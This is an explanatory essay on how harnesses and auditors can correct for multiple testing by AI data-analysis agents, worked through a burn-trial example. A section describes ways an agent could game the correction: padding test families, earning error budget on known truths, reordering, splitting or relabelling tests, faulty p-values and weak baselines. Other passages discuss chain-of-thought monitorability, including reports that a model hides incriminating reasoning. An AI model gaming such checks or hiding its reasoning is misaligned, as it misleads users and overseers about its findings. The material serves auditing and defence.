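The table requires only easy arithmetic. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on nine numerical tasks and told them not to use calculators. Almost all the models sorted numbers and found the largest in a list perfectly, and they did very well at addition. Division was much harder. Models that wrote little or no reasoning scored below 60%, and the others needed thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for a single calculation.

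Those scores understate how well a model could read the table. The problems used numbers with up to 15 significant digits, and the score is roughly the share of those digits that the model gets right before its first error. Getting three digits right scores only 20%, but two are enough to see that 3.4 divided by 1.4 is about 2.4. An agent can also avoid division by doubling each standard error and comparing the result with the estimate. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that most of the models it tested made a nontrivial number of errors when adding 20-digit numbers, but those are also far longer than the numbers in a results table.

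Models are less reliable at handling numbers in context. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 85% for GPT-5.4, 77% for Gemini 3 and 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic embedded in text. On questions about lists of 100 numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 98% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34%. Newer models have replaced all three, and none of these benchmarks used tables of estimates and standard errors from a data analysis.

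Mistakes of this size would do little to prevent false findings. If the agent overlooks each significant difference with a probability of 15%, its chance of finding at least one in the table is $1 - (1 - 0.05 \times 0.85)^{12}$, or 41%, compared with 46% for an agent that makes no mistakes.

### Reading the reasoning

An auditor can read the agent's reasoning and add any tests found there to the log. If the agent wrote that one of twelve groups stood out at 2.4 standard errors, the auditor can count all twelve as tests. But the reasoning text may be missing or incomplete, as with the summaries from OpenAI's models.

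*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models did well on challenging benchmarks. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a model's tendency to write out its reasoning from its need to do so. A model may have to work through a hard problem in text, but it can find the largest ratio in a short table without writing anything down. Good coverage on hard problems is therefore weak evidence that the text records every comparison in an easy problem.

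Models also leave out some of what influences them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) detected 52 unmentioned biases across several models and tasks. These biases changed the rate at which a model accepted a case by 3.4 percentage points on average, and 17 of the 52 had confidence intervals that included zero. The effects are small and concern a different kind of decision, but an agent could similarly choose a subgroup because of a number it never mentions.

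Monitoring reasoning text may also be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model card reports a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

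OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra's reasoning is less complete during ordinary data analysis. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods that don't rely only on the chain of thought. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps.

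Reasoning text can thus add tests to the count, but its silence about the other eleven groups is no reason to count only one.

### Scanning scripts for hand-computed statistics

Software can search scripts for arithmetic that amounts to a test, such as an estimate divided by its standard error or a 95% confidence interval built from the two. No published work appears to have measured how many hand-computed tests such a scan would find.

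Analysts often put variables on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which a scanner could mistake for computing a test statistic. A single line can also compute twelve ratios, so the scanner has to count the values produced and may have to run the code to do so. A scanner would find nothing in the original example, because the agent's code printed only differences and standard errors.

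### Charging for what the agent is shown

A third approach charges the agent for every result it receives. A table of twelve differences with standard errors counts as twelve tests, even if the agent never divides a difference by its standard error. The t-test on the chosen group adds nothing to the count, because it repeats a comparison already in the table. The adjusted p-value is $12 \times 0.015 = 0.18$.

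This approach is robust because the model learns about the dataset only through text and images that the harness returns. In *Fisher-R1*, for example, the environment that runs the agent's code returns data summaries, model outputs, diagnostics, test statistics and p-values. The harness can copy all of this without access to the model's reasoning. It also doesn't matter which program produced the numbers, so the agent incurs the charge for a background script's results when it opens the file containing them.

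The ordinary Bonferroni guarantee then covers whichever of the twelve differences the agent claims, however it chose. But the harness also has to account for how the code produced each number. If the script computes all twelve ratios and prints only the largest, the one number the agent sees should count as twelve tests. If the code is too tangled for an auditor to count the tests, the auditor can rerun the whole script on shuffled treatment labels. With twelve independent groups, the largest ratio would reach 2.43 in either direction in about 17% of the shuffles. For an agent that always tests the largest ratio, the replay correction would also give an adjusted p-value of about 0.17, and it doesn't require counting the tests.

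As with the risk score, counting rows does not cover every claim the agent could build from them. If the agent pooled all the groups in which the drug appeared to help and ran one test on them, a useless drug would still pass a Bonferroni correction for thirteen tests about 8% of the time, assuming the groups are equally precise.

### What it overcharges

Correcting for every test is most clearly too strict when the agent would have tested the same group whatever the table contained, because there was no selection to correct for. If its test had 80% power at the 0.05 level, correcting for twelve tests reduces the power to about 47%. The user can avoid this loss by declaring the claim in advance.

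The agent is also charged too much when rows overlap. If the table listed men, patients over 50 and patients with deep burns, many patients would appear in more than one row, so the differences would be correlated. Shuffling the labels accounts for that overlap. Printing the same table again should add no charge, just like an exact rerun. A table of healing times that combines treated and untreated patients should also add no charge, since it doesn't compare the two.

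Raw data are the hardest case because an agent that reads all 1,200 rows, including treatment and healing time, could compare any groups, and no useful number of tests would cover all those comparisons. But an agent usually looks at a few rows just to learn how the file is organised. The harness can give it a copy with shuffled treatment labels instead. The copy has the same columns and missing values but shows nothing about the drug's effect.

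## Restarts, subagents and shared memory

A harness can charge an agent for every result it receives and still undercount the search if the search takes more than one session. Suppose the agent on the burn trial starts ten subagents, which are further agents that it delegates work to, and gives each one a different group of outcomes. Each subagent corrects its own tests and keeps its family-wise error rate at 5%. If the drug does nothing and the subagents' errors are independent, the chance that at least one reports a false positive is

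$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 40\%.$$

When the ten subagents' results are not independent, the chance that at least one reports a false positive could be anywhere from 5%, if all ten run the same analysis, to 50%, if their false positives never coincide. Each subagent has applied a valid correction, but only to its own share of the search.

### How a search spreads over sessions

The simplest case is a restart. Suppose a session allows ten tests at 0.005 each, and the agent uses them all without finding anything. The user then opens a new session on the same data, and the harness issues a fresh budget of 0.05. If the sessions are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, five of them have a 23% chance of producing at least one. A user who keeps restarting will need twenty sessions on average to get a false positive, which would cost about $34 at the price Miao and colleagues paid per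 run.

Running the sessions in parallel and reporting the best one carries the same risk and takes less time. Even if the reported p-value is already corrected for its own session, it also has to be corrected for the other sessions. If the smallest adjusted p-value from ten runs is 0.03, a Bonferroni correction for the runs raises it to 0.30. That is probably too strict for ten copies of one model, because their analyses are likely to overlap. An auditor with all ten logs can pool the tests, remove exact repeats and shuffle the treatment labels, as with a single log.

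The lead agent may receive only a short summary from each subagent, so some tests can go missing from the count. The harness therefore has to record which agent started which and combine their logs. It can also divide the error budget before the subagents start. Giving each of the ten subagents a budget of 0.005 keeps the overall family-wise error rate within 5%, no matter how their tests are related. The shares don't have to be equal, so a user who cares most about wound closure could give the subagent studying it 0.03 and split the other 0.02 among the remaining nine.

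Memory files, which many agents use to save notes for later sessions, cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the agent that looked at twelve subgroups notes that the drug seems to help patients aged 30 to 49 with deep burns. The next session reads the note, declares this hypothesis before opening the data, runs one test and gets $p = 0.015$. Its log shows a single test, declared in advance, but the hypothesis came from the same patients. The correction should still cover all twelve subgroups, and the finding still fails it. If the second session had tested the hypothesis on new patients, its test would need no correction for the earlier twelve. An auditor can tell these cases apart if the log records which notes the agent read and which version of the data it used.

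### Restarts for ordinary reasons

Agents also stop and restart for reasons unrelated to statistical significance. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) reports five runs in which a coding agent chose its own research question, carried out the study and wrote a paper. The runs needed 12 messages to resume after hitting usage limits and two more after the model was temporarily at capacity.

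A resumed session should keep its old error budget balance, which the harness should store outside the conversation. In three of Fujimura's runs, software automatically shortened the agent's conversation, and the agent then responded a second time to an old message telling it to resume. As a result, it gave itself as much as 260 seconds of extra time. An agent that tracked its error budget in the conversation could just as easily credit itself twice.

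A crash that reveals no result should not count as a test, even if the agent has to start a new session. A retry after the user has seen a result should count, whether the user was fishing for significance or thought the first report was badly written. The chance of a false positive is the same in both cases, so a correction doesn't require anyone to judge why a session ended. Intent matters more if a developer wants to penalise deliberate restarts in training, because an agent that ran out of context has done nothing wrong.

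### What the budget should belong to

If a session is too small a unit, the budget could apply to a larger one. Every choice of unit leaves some tests uncounted or charges some people for searches that have little to do with their own.

| Unit | What shares a budget | How tests escape | Who pays too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Tests in one continuous run | A restart or a subagent | An agent that runs many unrelated tests |
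| User | All sessions from one account | A colleague or a second account | Someone who works on many datasets |
| Project | All sessions in one workspace | A new workspace with the same data | A team with several separate questions |
| Research question | All tests of that question | Rewording the question after a result | Someone who tests the question on new data |
| Dataset | All tests on the same data | An altered or unrecognised copy | Someone with an unrelated question |

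If the test budget belongs to the dataset, restarting an agent doesn't reset it, because the patients are the same. This also covers memory files, since a test prompted by a saved note draws on the same budget as the analysis behind the note. But the harness has to recognise the dataset after it has been edited. A simple hash changes when someone renames a column or drops one row, so the harness needs to track where each file came from.

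*Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) argues for correcting across separate analyses of the same data. In its example, one researcher runs two tests and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. After a Bonferroni correction, only the first is significant. If the researcher instead runs only the first test and publishes the data, a second researcher can run the other test and report $p = 0.04$ as significant, so the same two tests give two significant results instead of one.

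Thompson and colleagues argue that a second test doesn't start a new family just because it is run later or by a different person. If it did, researchers could avoid correction by waiting between tests or by crowdsourcing the analysis. The argument applies directly to agents, because a test run in a new session is a later test by a nominally different tester.

Under this argument, tests on the same dataset can belong to different families. Thompson and colleagues suggest asking whether the tests would belong together if someone ran them all at once. A study of hospital costs in the burn data could have its own family if its question is truly separate. In principle, then, the most natural unit is the research question on a given dataset. But an agent can write a plausible new question after each result, so a harness should charge tests to the dataset as a whole unless the user separated the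 questions in advance.

### What happens when nobody counts earlier analyses

Thompson and colleagues illustrated the problem with brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, a widely shared dataset. They tested whether each of 182 behavioural measures was related to the thickness of the cortex in 68 places, 12,376 tests in all. Correcting for all the tests together left two significant findings. When they treated each measure as a separate study and applied a Bonferroni correction for only its 68 tests, 30 findings were significant, enough for 29 papers with a positive result.

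They interpret the increase as mostly false positives, but the data are not enough to confirm this. If none of the relationships were real, 182 separate studies would produce an average of about nine papers with a false positive, far fewer than 29. Some of the extra findings may therefore be real effects that the joint correction was too strict to detect.

The researchers also compared three ways to correct for earlier studies. One gives each new test half of the remaining error budget. Another is alpha-investing, which refills the budget after discoveries. The third, which they call alpha-debt, tests the $i$-th hypothesis at $0.05/i$ and leaves earlier decisions unchanged. Its total error can grow, but slowly. After 100 tests, the chance of at least one false positive is at most

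$$0.05\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{100}\right) = 26\%,$$

compared with 99% for uncorrected independent tests. With the brain studies in random order, alpha-debt gave 2.8 findings on average, alpha-investing 0.5 and the halving rule 0.3.

Alpha-debt also needs only a count of earlier tests, whereas alpha-investing needs the whole sequence of results. If researchers report only their discoveries, alpha-investing keeps adding to the budget without deducting enough, and its thresholds become too lenient. The same would happen if agents registered only their successful sessions. Thompson and colleagues suggest that data repositories track the tests people run. Agents' logs could make this much easier, provided their users submit the logs of failed sessions too.

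### Making each user pay for a test

In a quality-preserving database, users add data in exchange for running tests. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (Aharoni and Rosset, 2013) illustrates this with a database of 857 samples, exactly enough for researcher A to run a test at the 0.05 level with 90% power. Researcher B has just run another test at the 0.001 level, so the manager lowers A's threshold to 0.049. A would now need 863 samples for the same power, and because B caused the shortage, B supplies the six extra samples or pays for them.

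In the full system, a user states the effect size to detect and the power required, and the manager sets the threshold and the price. If $W_{j-1}$ is the error budget left before test $j$, a user who adds $c_j$ samples gets the threshold

$$\alpha_j = W_{j-1}\,(1 - q^{c_j}),$$

where $q$ is a fixed number slightly below 1. The manager charges the smallest $c_j$ that gives the requested power. The thresholds never add up to more than the initial budget, so the family-wise error rate stays within it.

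Suppose the database starts with 2,000 samples, a budget of 0.05 and $q = 0.999$. A user wants a one-sided test with 95% power to detect a mean one-tenth of a standard deviation above zero. By the formula, the user must add 42 samples and gets a threshold of about 0.0021. The next user who makes an identical request must add only 38, because although the budget has shrunk, the larger sample can reach the same power at a stricter threshold. For many common tests, Aharoni and Rosset prove that the number of samples a given request requires never exceeds a fixed limit, however many tests come before it.

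Discoveries can make the price much lower. Aharoni and Rosset ran 1,000 simulations of 100 tests each, in which 10% of the tests on average concerned real effects. In one version, the manager adds to the budget after each discovery and spends the addition freely on later tests. The price usually fell to zero after the first discovery and stayed there, and from the 78th test onward it was zero in every simulation. The average number of false positives rose from 0.03 to 0.12 per 100 tests. This version controls only the marginal false discovery rate, and it assumes that earlier decisions do not make a false positive more likely than the threshold allows. Aharoni and Rosset think this assumption is often roughly true when different groups study different aspects of the data. The assumption is much less plausible when ten copies of one agent test related outcomes on the same patients.

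Whoever runs the database must also hide its data from users or trust them not to explore it. Aharoni and Rosset propose using such a database for replication in genetics, where leading journals already require researchers to confirm major findings on independent data. A research community might start with data from 500 patients and 500 healthy people. A group that had found ten promising genetic variants in its own data would submit only those ten for testing. Agents could use the database in the same way, but it would not help with a finished burn trial that cannot recruit more patients.

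### Should later users pay for earlier ones?

If a dataset has a fixed budget, the outcome of a test depends on when it is run. Under the halving rule, the eleventh test has a threshold of about 0.00002, so a careful researcher with one good hypothesis could fail because ten others had already tested bad ones. Robertson and colleagues expect resistance even within organisations. Drug companies that share a trial may reject a stricter threshold than their competitors get, and product teams may object if their threshold depends on other teams' experiments.

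Agents could make this much worse. In the simulated trials by Gunsilius and colleagues, most agents corrected for a median of more than 300 tests. After one such session on a public dataset, the next user's alpha-debt threshold would be about 0.00017.

Defenders of a shared budget can answer that without the correction, readers get more false findings. The quality-preserving database is a more direct answer because it requires users to add data to offset their own tests. It also protects latecomers by limiting how much data they must add, as in the example where the second user added 38 samples instead of 42. Where users cannot add data, an organisation could give each team a fixed share of the error budget, so that one team's agents cannot use up another's.

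Thompson and colleagues also suggest a grace period in which researchers see a description of the data and register their analyses before anyone gets access. These analyses can then form separate families. Agents weaken this 2020 proposal because a single agent could register thousands of hypotheses in an afternoon. A repository would have to limit how many hypotheses each team registers or treat each team's list as one family.

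Robertson and colleagues describe another approach for sequences in which a long run of failures has almost emptied the budget. A rule with decaying memory gives recent discoveries more weight than old ones and can pause testing to let the budget recover. Its guarantee therefore no longer covers the dataset's whole history equally. Thompson and colleagues conclude that no correction can protect the original researchers' incentive to share, keep access open and hold the false-positive rate steady all at once.

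### Tests that run at the same time

A shared budget also has to work when several subagents use it at once. If ten subagents check the balance before any has finished, each may see the full amount and spend it. *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* (Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan, 2018) shows that ignoring unfinished tests can break the error guarantee. In the paper's simulation of the online rule LORD with a 5% target, ignoring them kept the false discovery rate within the target only when at least 40% of the hypotheses were real effects.

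Their solution sets each test's threshold when the test starts, using outcomes only from tests that have already finished. The rule treats unfinished tests as if they will have the worst outcome. With LORD, this means deducting their thresholds from the budget and adding nothing for discoveries they might produce. Running tests in parallel therefore saves time but reduces power. In Sargsyan's wine example, the first discovery raised the second threshold to 0.00247. If the two tests had started together, the second threshold would have been only about 0.00006.

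The harness can avoid this loss if a test doesn't need its threshold until the p-value arrives, as in an ordinary analysis of a finished dataset. It can queue the results and charge them one at a time. An agent that runs live experiments, like those in Lindon's proposal for Netflix, needs the threshold earlier because the threshold determines when an experiment can stop. The harness can also wait for all ten subagents and correct their results as a batch. Robertson and colleagues describe online batch procedures that have more power than testing one result at a time.

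Shared data cause a harder problem because the tests may depend on one another. Zrnic and colleagues treat earlier tests that may be related to the next one as if they were unfinished, so the rule ignores any discoveries they made. This works well if only neighbouring tests share data. If all the subagents analyse the same patients, every earlier test may be related to the next one, and the rule just divides up a fixed budget that discoveries cannot replenish. With ten subagents and equal shares, each is back to the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005.

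Giving each subagent its own budget and controlling its false discovery rate separately does not control the rate for their combined list. If there are no real effects, the combined rate is the same 40% as in the opening example. Zrnic and colleagues note that results from separate procedures can be pooled if each controls the marginal false discovery rate. This is roughly true when each procedure makes many discoveries, but not when there are no real effects. Ten independent subagents, each with a 5% chance of making one false discovery, would then have a combined marginal rate of about 46% by the paper's definition.

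### How current systems separate runs

Fujimura's system separated runs without strict access controls. Each run kept append-only records of its plans, claims and calls to other models. A separate configuration folder hid the user's memories and earlier conversations from the agent. The instructions also forbade the agent from reading the folders of earlier runs, but the access controls did not prevent it.

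Fujimura states that no run had access to another, but this is true only if the agents obeyed their instructions. A sandbox like Sargsyan's would enforce the separation by hiding earlier runs as well as validation data.

Information can also pass between runs through the people and software that manage them. During the 13 development runs, a management agent read each finished paper and wrote an assessment that influenced the instructions for later runs. Fujimura froze the instructions before the four preregistered runs, so later assessments could not change them.

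The study's plan also required a report on every run that started, which guarded against reporting only the best one. After seeing three results, Fujimura changed the plan by counting an earlier pilot as one of the five runs and cancelling the last run, a change the paper discloses. Someone selecting runs for significance could use the same freedom to stop after a favourable result, so the number of runs needs to be fixed as firmly as the number of tests.

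Even perfectly isolated runs can use the same dataset. Four of Fujimura's five studies used the same set of satellite embeddings, which are numerical summaries of satellite images, and two used the same inventory of American wetlands. Isolating runs would stop one from testing another's findings as if they were new, but only a count attached to the dataset would show that two studies had searched the wetlands data.

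## How an agent can game the correction

Even if the harness correctly counts every test in every session, an agent can still get a false claim accepted by exploiting how the correction sets its thresholds. An auditor who checked only the number of tests would find nothing wrong.

Most of these exploits are theoretical. Sargsyan, who built a correction into an agent's harness, reports no attempt by a model to game it, and the statisticians who described the weaknesses were writing about human experimenters and companies. The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested could avoid the correction more easily, by calculating a corrected p-value and still leading with the uncorrected one. A harness that enforces the correction prevents this. If developers also reward a model for every claim that survives the correction, training will favour whatever behaviour gets more claims through, even if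 the model does not intend to deceive.

### Padding the family

An agent has tested ten doubtful hypotheses on the burn data. The smallest p-value is 0.03 and the rest are far larger. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a target FDR of 5%, the smallest of the ten has a threshold of 0.005, so the claim fails. The agent then tests twenty things that every burns specialist already knows, such as that deeper burns take longer to heal. All twenty p-values are tiny. The doubtful result now ranks 21st of 30, which gives it a threshold of

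$$\frac{21}{30}\times 0.05 = 0.035,$$

and it passes, although the evidence for it is the same as before.

The procedure still controls the FDR for the list as a whole. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (Barber and Samworth, 2025) explains that, for independent tests, the FDR equals the target multiplied by the share of tested hypotheses that are truly null. If all ten doubtful hypotheses are null, the FDR is $0.05 \times 10/30$, or 1.7%. A single false claim makes up less than 5% of a list of 21 discoveries. But the user already knew the other twenty, and the chance of at least one false positive among the ten hypotheses that matter has risen from 5% to 30%.

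Barber and Samworth quote Finner and Roters, who in 2001 called this "cheating with FDR". In their version, an experimenter pairs one doubtful hypothesis with one that is almost certain to pass. A false discovery would then make up only half of the list, so the experimenter could test the doubtful hypothesis at 10% and keep the FDR at 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure never accepts a p-value above its target, so padding can at most cancel the correction. A modified version that estimates the share of true nulls and relaxes the thresholds to match can accept p-values above the target. If it correctly estimated that a third of the thirty hypotheses were null, it would triple the thresholds, and the doubtful claim would pass with any p-value up to 0.105.

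Zhao and colleagues argue that the guarantee does carry over to a user's most important discoveries if the tests are independent and the user picks those discoveries without regard to their p-values. Padding shows that this condition is too weak. Before it sees any p-value, the agent can decide to report only discoveries from the ten doubtful hypotheses. If all ten are null, it will still have a false discovery to report 30% of the time. The guarantee carries over only if a discovery's importance is also unrelated to whether it is true, but new claims are usually less certain than old ones.

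In the log, padding looks like thirty valid tests with correct p-values. To detect it, an auditor has to notice that twenty of the hypotheses were obvious, or that the agent added them after a disappointing result.

Padding doesn't help the agent under Holm's procedure. The twenty certainties pass first, and the best doubtful p-value then has a threshold of $0.05/10 = 0.005$, the same as without padding. But Holm's procedure has less power than FDR control when many hypotheses are true, which is why people usually prefer the FDR. A user who wants to keep the FDR can instead impose a novelty requirement and put tests of established facts in a separate family. Someone then has to decide which facts are established, which is easy for burn depth but hard for an effect that two small trials have reported. A strict rule would also discourage useful replications.

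Weights are a more gradual version of the same idea. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) gives each hypothesis a penalty weight based on its importance and controls the weighted share of false discoveries. If each certainty has a weight of 0.01 and the doubtful claim has a weight of 1, that share is 83% when the doubtful claim is false, compared with 4.8% without weights. The user or the harness has to set the weights, because an agent that set its own could give every certainty full weight.

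Barber and Samworth also mention the local FDR, which estimates how likely a particular discovery is to be false by comparing it with other results of about the same strength. Twenty tiny p-values would therefore not make a p-value of 0.03 look better, but thirty tests are far too few to estimate the local FDR reliably.

### Earning budget on certainties

An agent can also game an online procedure by first testing hypotheses it already knows are true, because each discovery adds to the error budget. Take alpha-investing with an initial budget of 0.05 and a further 0.05 for each discovery. An agent with ten doubtful hypotheses can test each at a level of about 0.005. If it first tests twenty certainties, the budget grows to 1.05, and it can then test all ten at 0.095, which is more lenient than the usual uncorrected threshold of 0.05. If the ten are null and the tests are independent, the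 chance of at least one false discovery is 63%.

This is consistent with the guarantee in Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing*, which covers only the marginal false discovery rate. The ten tests produce 0.95 false discoveries on average, out of about 21 discoveries in all, or 4.5%.

Ramdas and colleagues call the problem piggybacking, because later tests benefit from the success of earlier ones. They describe it as a side effect of the rules, not a deliberate trick. In their example, a company that runs many product experiments builds up a large budget during a period when most changes work. When the good ideas run out, the generous thresholds let through a burst of false discoveries, although the FDR over the whole history stays on target. When Ramdas and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests of mostly real effects followed by 1,000 of mostly null ones, the online rule LORD++ produced such a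 burst.

Their remedy is to let old discoveries fade. At each new test, the decaying-memory FDR multiplies every earlier discovery, true or false, by a factor $\delta$:

$$\text{mem-FDR}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{\text{false discoveries } t \le T} \delta^{\,T-t}}{\max\bigl(\sum_{\text{all discoveries } t \le T} \delta^{\,T-t},\,1\bigr)}\right].$$

With $\delta = 0.99$, a discovery from 100 tests ago counts 0.37 times as much as a new one. Budget earned from discoveries fades at the same rate, so the agent cannot save it indefinitely. In the simulation, a fading version of LORD++ greatly reduced the burst of false discoveries but lost some power in the second half.

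Giving older tests less weight works better for a company whose success rate changes over time than for an agent that deliberately pads its record with claims it knows will pass. The agent can avoid most of the discount by testing those claims immediately before the doubtful one. With $\delta = 0.99$, twenty sure claims still count for 18, so a false claim makes up 5.3% of the weighted total, compared with 4.8% without the discount. A much smaller $\delta$ would limit the padding, but it would also take away budget that an honest agent had earned.

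An agent could also exploit fading to refill its budget. After a long run of failures uses up the budget, the procedure of Ramdas and colleagues can stop testing until its old discoveries have faded, then start again with a full budget. In their simulation, it restarted once the faded total fell below 0.1. With $\delta = 0.99$, that takes about 230 steps after a single discovery, and an agent could skip 230 steps in moments if the harness counted idle steps. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) applies decaying memory to several online rules so that a monitoring system never permanently runs out of budget. Such a system keeps receiving new data, but a finished burn trial does not, so the harness has no good reason to restore the budget.

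Limiting how much a certainty adds to the budget is more effective. With a penalty weight of 0.01, each certainty after the first adds 0.0005 instead of 0.05. LORD also gives some protection because it releases each addition slowly. With the settings of Sargsyan's worked example, twenty certainties raise the next threshold to about 0.0064, compared with 0.00027 for a first test. A doubtful claim with $p = 0.005$ would then pass, but one with $p = 0.03$ would still fail. A rule that never adds to the budget removes the incentive, but an honest agent then gets no benefit from its real discoveries.

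Intent is hard to infer from the log, because a sensible agent also tests its strongest hypotheses first. In Aharoni and Rosset's general version of alpha-investing, the agent can accept a stricter threshold in exchange for a larger addition to its budget if the test succeeds, which has no downside when success is certain. Ramdas and colleagues likewise note that someone who knew which effects were strong would test them as strictly as possible and save the added budget for later tests. An agent trained to make as many discoveries as it can might well learn the same strategy.

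### Reordering, splitting and relabelling tests

An agent using an online procedure may order its tests by prior knowledge, but the guarantee fails if it orders them by their results. For example, an agent might print a table of ten differences with standard errors, then submit the clearest one as its first formal test. If the rule gives the first test half of the permitted error, the threshold is 0.025. A true null hypothesis chosen without looking at the results would pass 2.5% of the time, but the best of ten independent true nulls would pass 22% of the time.

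If the log records when the agent first saw each estimate, a reviewer can tell whether it saw the results before choosing the order in which to submit them. When the harness displays a table of ten results, it can charge for all ten, whatever order the agent submits them in. The agent must then either choose its order while it knows least about the data or accept a charge for looking.

An agent can also split a family of tests into smaller ones. Suppose it runs forty tests, five subgroups for each of eight outcomes, and declares each outcome a separate study. The Bonferroni threshold for each test rises from 0.00125 to 0.01. If all forty tests are independent and null, the chance of at least one false positive rises from 5% to 33%.

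*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) gives a principled defence of small families. It argues that a conclusion about one hypothesis needs error control for that hypothesis alone, and that a larger family's error rate matters only for claims about the whole family. By this reasoning, the agent could test all forty hypotheses at 0.05. That is defensible if it reports every result and the reader cares about one particular hypothesis. If the agent reports only its best result, it has an 87% chance of having a false positive to report.

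Padding makes a family larger and splitting makes it smaller, so a limit on size would not stop both. The user has to fix the families before the agent sees any results. This leaves the agent less free to follow an unexpected lead. As a compromise, the user can reserve part of the permitted error, say 0.01 of the 0.05, for unforeseen questions. A planned family of twenty tests would then have a Bonferroni threshold of 0.002 instead of 0.0025.

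Relabelling is subtler because honest analysts can disagree about which tests count, and an agent can exploit this. Suppose it compares treated and untreated patients on twenty outcomes, then describes fifteen of the comparisons as sanity checks. A result with $p = 0.006$ passes a correction for the remaining five tests, although it would fail a correction for all twenty.

The harness can require a label before each test runs and prevent a diagnostic from becoming a claim later. But the agent could run a comparison as a "diagnostic", see that it looks good, and then register a slightly different version as its main test. The harness should therefore classify tests by what the code does, and charge for any comparison of an outcome between treated and untreated patients. This will sometimes mean charging for a genuine check, such as an early look at the outcomes to find data-entry errors.

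### Invalid p-values and weak baselines

The exploits so far all use valid p-values. If the p-values are wrong, counting every test and staying within the budget gives no protection. In Sargsyan's wine example, a faulty test led to three discoveries and a valid test led to none.

The table gives both sets of p-values for the five changes to the classifier, with passing results in bold. Sargsyan reports the thresholds for the valid test, and those for the faulty test follow from LORD's formula.

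| Change | Faulty p-value | Threshold | Valid p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF kernel | 1.000 | 0.00134 | 0.856 | 0.00134 |
| Rescaled measurements | **0.00004** | 0.00029 | 0.250 | 0.00029 |
| Tuned regularization | **0.00006** | 0.00159 | 1.000 | 0.00025 |
| Polynomial kernel | 0.016 | 0.00184 | 0.773 | 0.00021 |
| Fewer measurements | **0.00009** | 0.00071 | 0.125 | 0.00017 |

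The faulty test produced three unjustified discoveries, and the first made the next threshold about six times as lenient, so invalid p-values can also loosen the thresholds for later tests. Sargsyan notes that rescaling helps on these data, so the first discovery may be true, but the evidence for it was much weaker than the p-value suggested. The result by Robertson and colleagues on slightly invalid p-values gives little reassurance here, because the faulty test rejected 37% of true null hypotheses at the 0.05 level, 7.4 times as many as it should. With an error that large, their result can at best limit the FDR to 37% instead of 5%.

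This test was part of Sargsyan's original harness, and no agent chose it to get a better result. Even a competent designer can easily make this mistake. An agent under pressure could make a similar choice in the burn trial. If the data contain ten nearly identical photographs of each wound, treating each photograph as a separate patient raises the false-positive rate of a 0.05 test to about 54%. The log would contain one test and a very small p-value, and only someone who read the code would see the problem.

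An auditor can check for it by rerunning the code on shuffled data, keeping each patient's photographs together. A thousand shuffles are enough to show that a test rejects 54% of the time instead of 5%, but too few to check its accuracy at a threshold of 0.0003, where a valid test would reject less than once per thousand shuffles on average.

Sargsyan now has the harness run the test, which prevents the agent from substituting a faulty one. But the harness supports only the designs its developer foresaw, and a valid test may need more data than the user has. With Sargsyan's sign-flipping test, if the old and new classifiers differ on only three examples, the p-value cannot be lower than $1/2^3$, or 0.125, however good the new classifier is. To meet the last threshold in the table, the two classifiers would have to differ on at least 13 examples, with the new one better on all of them.

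An agent can get a misleading claim past a valid test by using a weak baseline. In Sargsyan's system, the harness controls the data and the test, but the model writes the function that supplies the baseline, so it could supply a badly tuned classifier that almost any change would beat. The p-value would be correct, because the new classifier is better than that baseline, but the claim of an improvement over normal practice would be false. Sargsyan lists this as a gap in the framework and reports no case of a model exploiting it. Because an agent is almost certain to beat a weak baseline, it could also use such comparisons to earn budget for other claims.

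The log contains the baseline's code and score, which a specialist can compare with published results. A safer rule requires the user to supply the baseline before the session and tune it as carefully as the agent tunes its own method. That takes expert time for every new task, and an unfamiliar problem may have no accepted baseline.

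## Whether charging for tests discourages exploration

A correction changes how much an agent gains from another test, even if the agent never tries to game it. Suppose a developer gives an agent one point if any result is significant, and the data contain no real effects. With one test at the 0.05 level, the agent earns the point 5% of the time. With twenty independent tests, it earns the point 64% of the time, so it gains by running more tests. If the developer gives the point only when a result is significant after a Bonferroni correction, the agent earns it at most 5% of the time, whether it runs twenty tests or two hundred.

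The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. The table shows this for an effect that a single test on 200 patients would detect 80% of the time, assuming a normally distributed test statistic.

| Tests corrected for | Threshold | Power with 200 patients | Patients needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 200 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 50% | 340 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 25% | 480 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 10% | 610 |

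Under a Bonferroni charge, the first few extra tests reduce power the most. The second test lowers it from 80% to 71%, while the 101st lowers it by about a tenth of a percentage point. The charge therefore discourages further testing most for a careful agent that would run two or three tests, and hardly at all for one that has already run a hundred.

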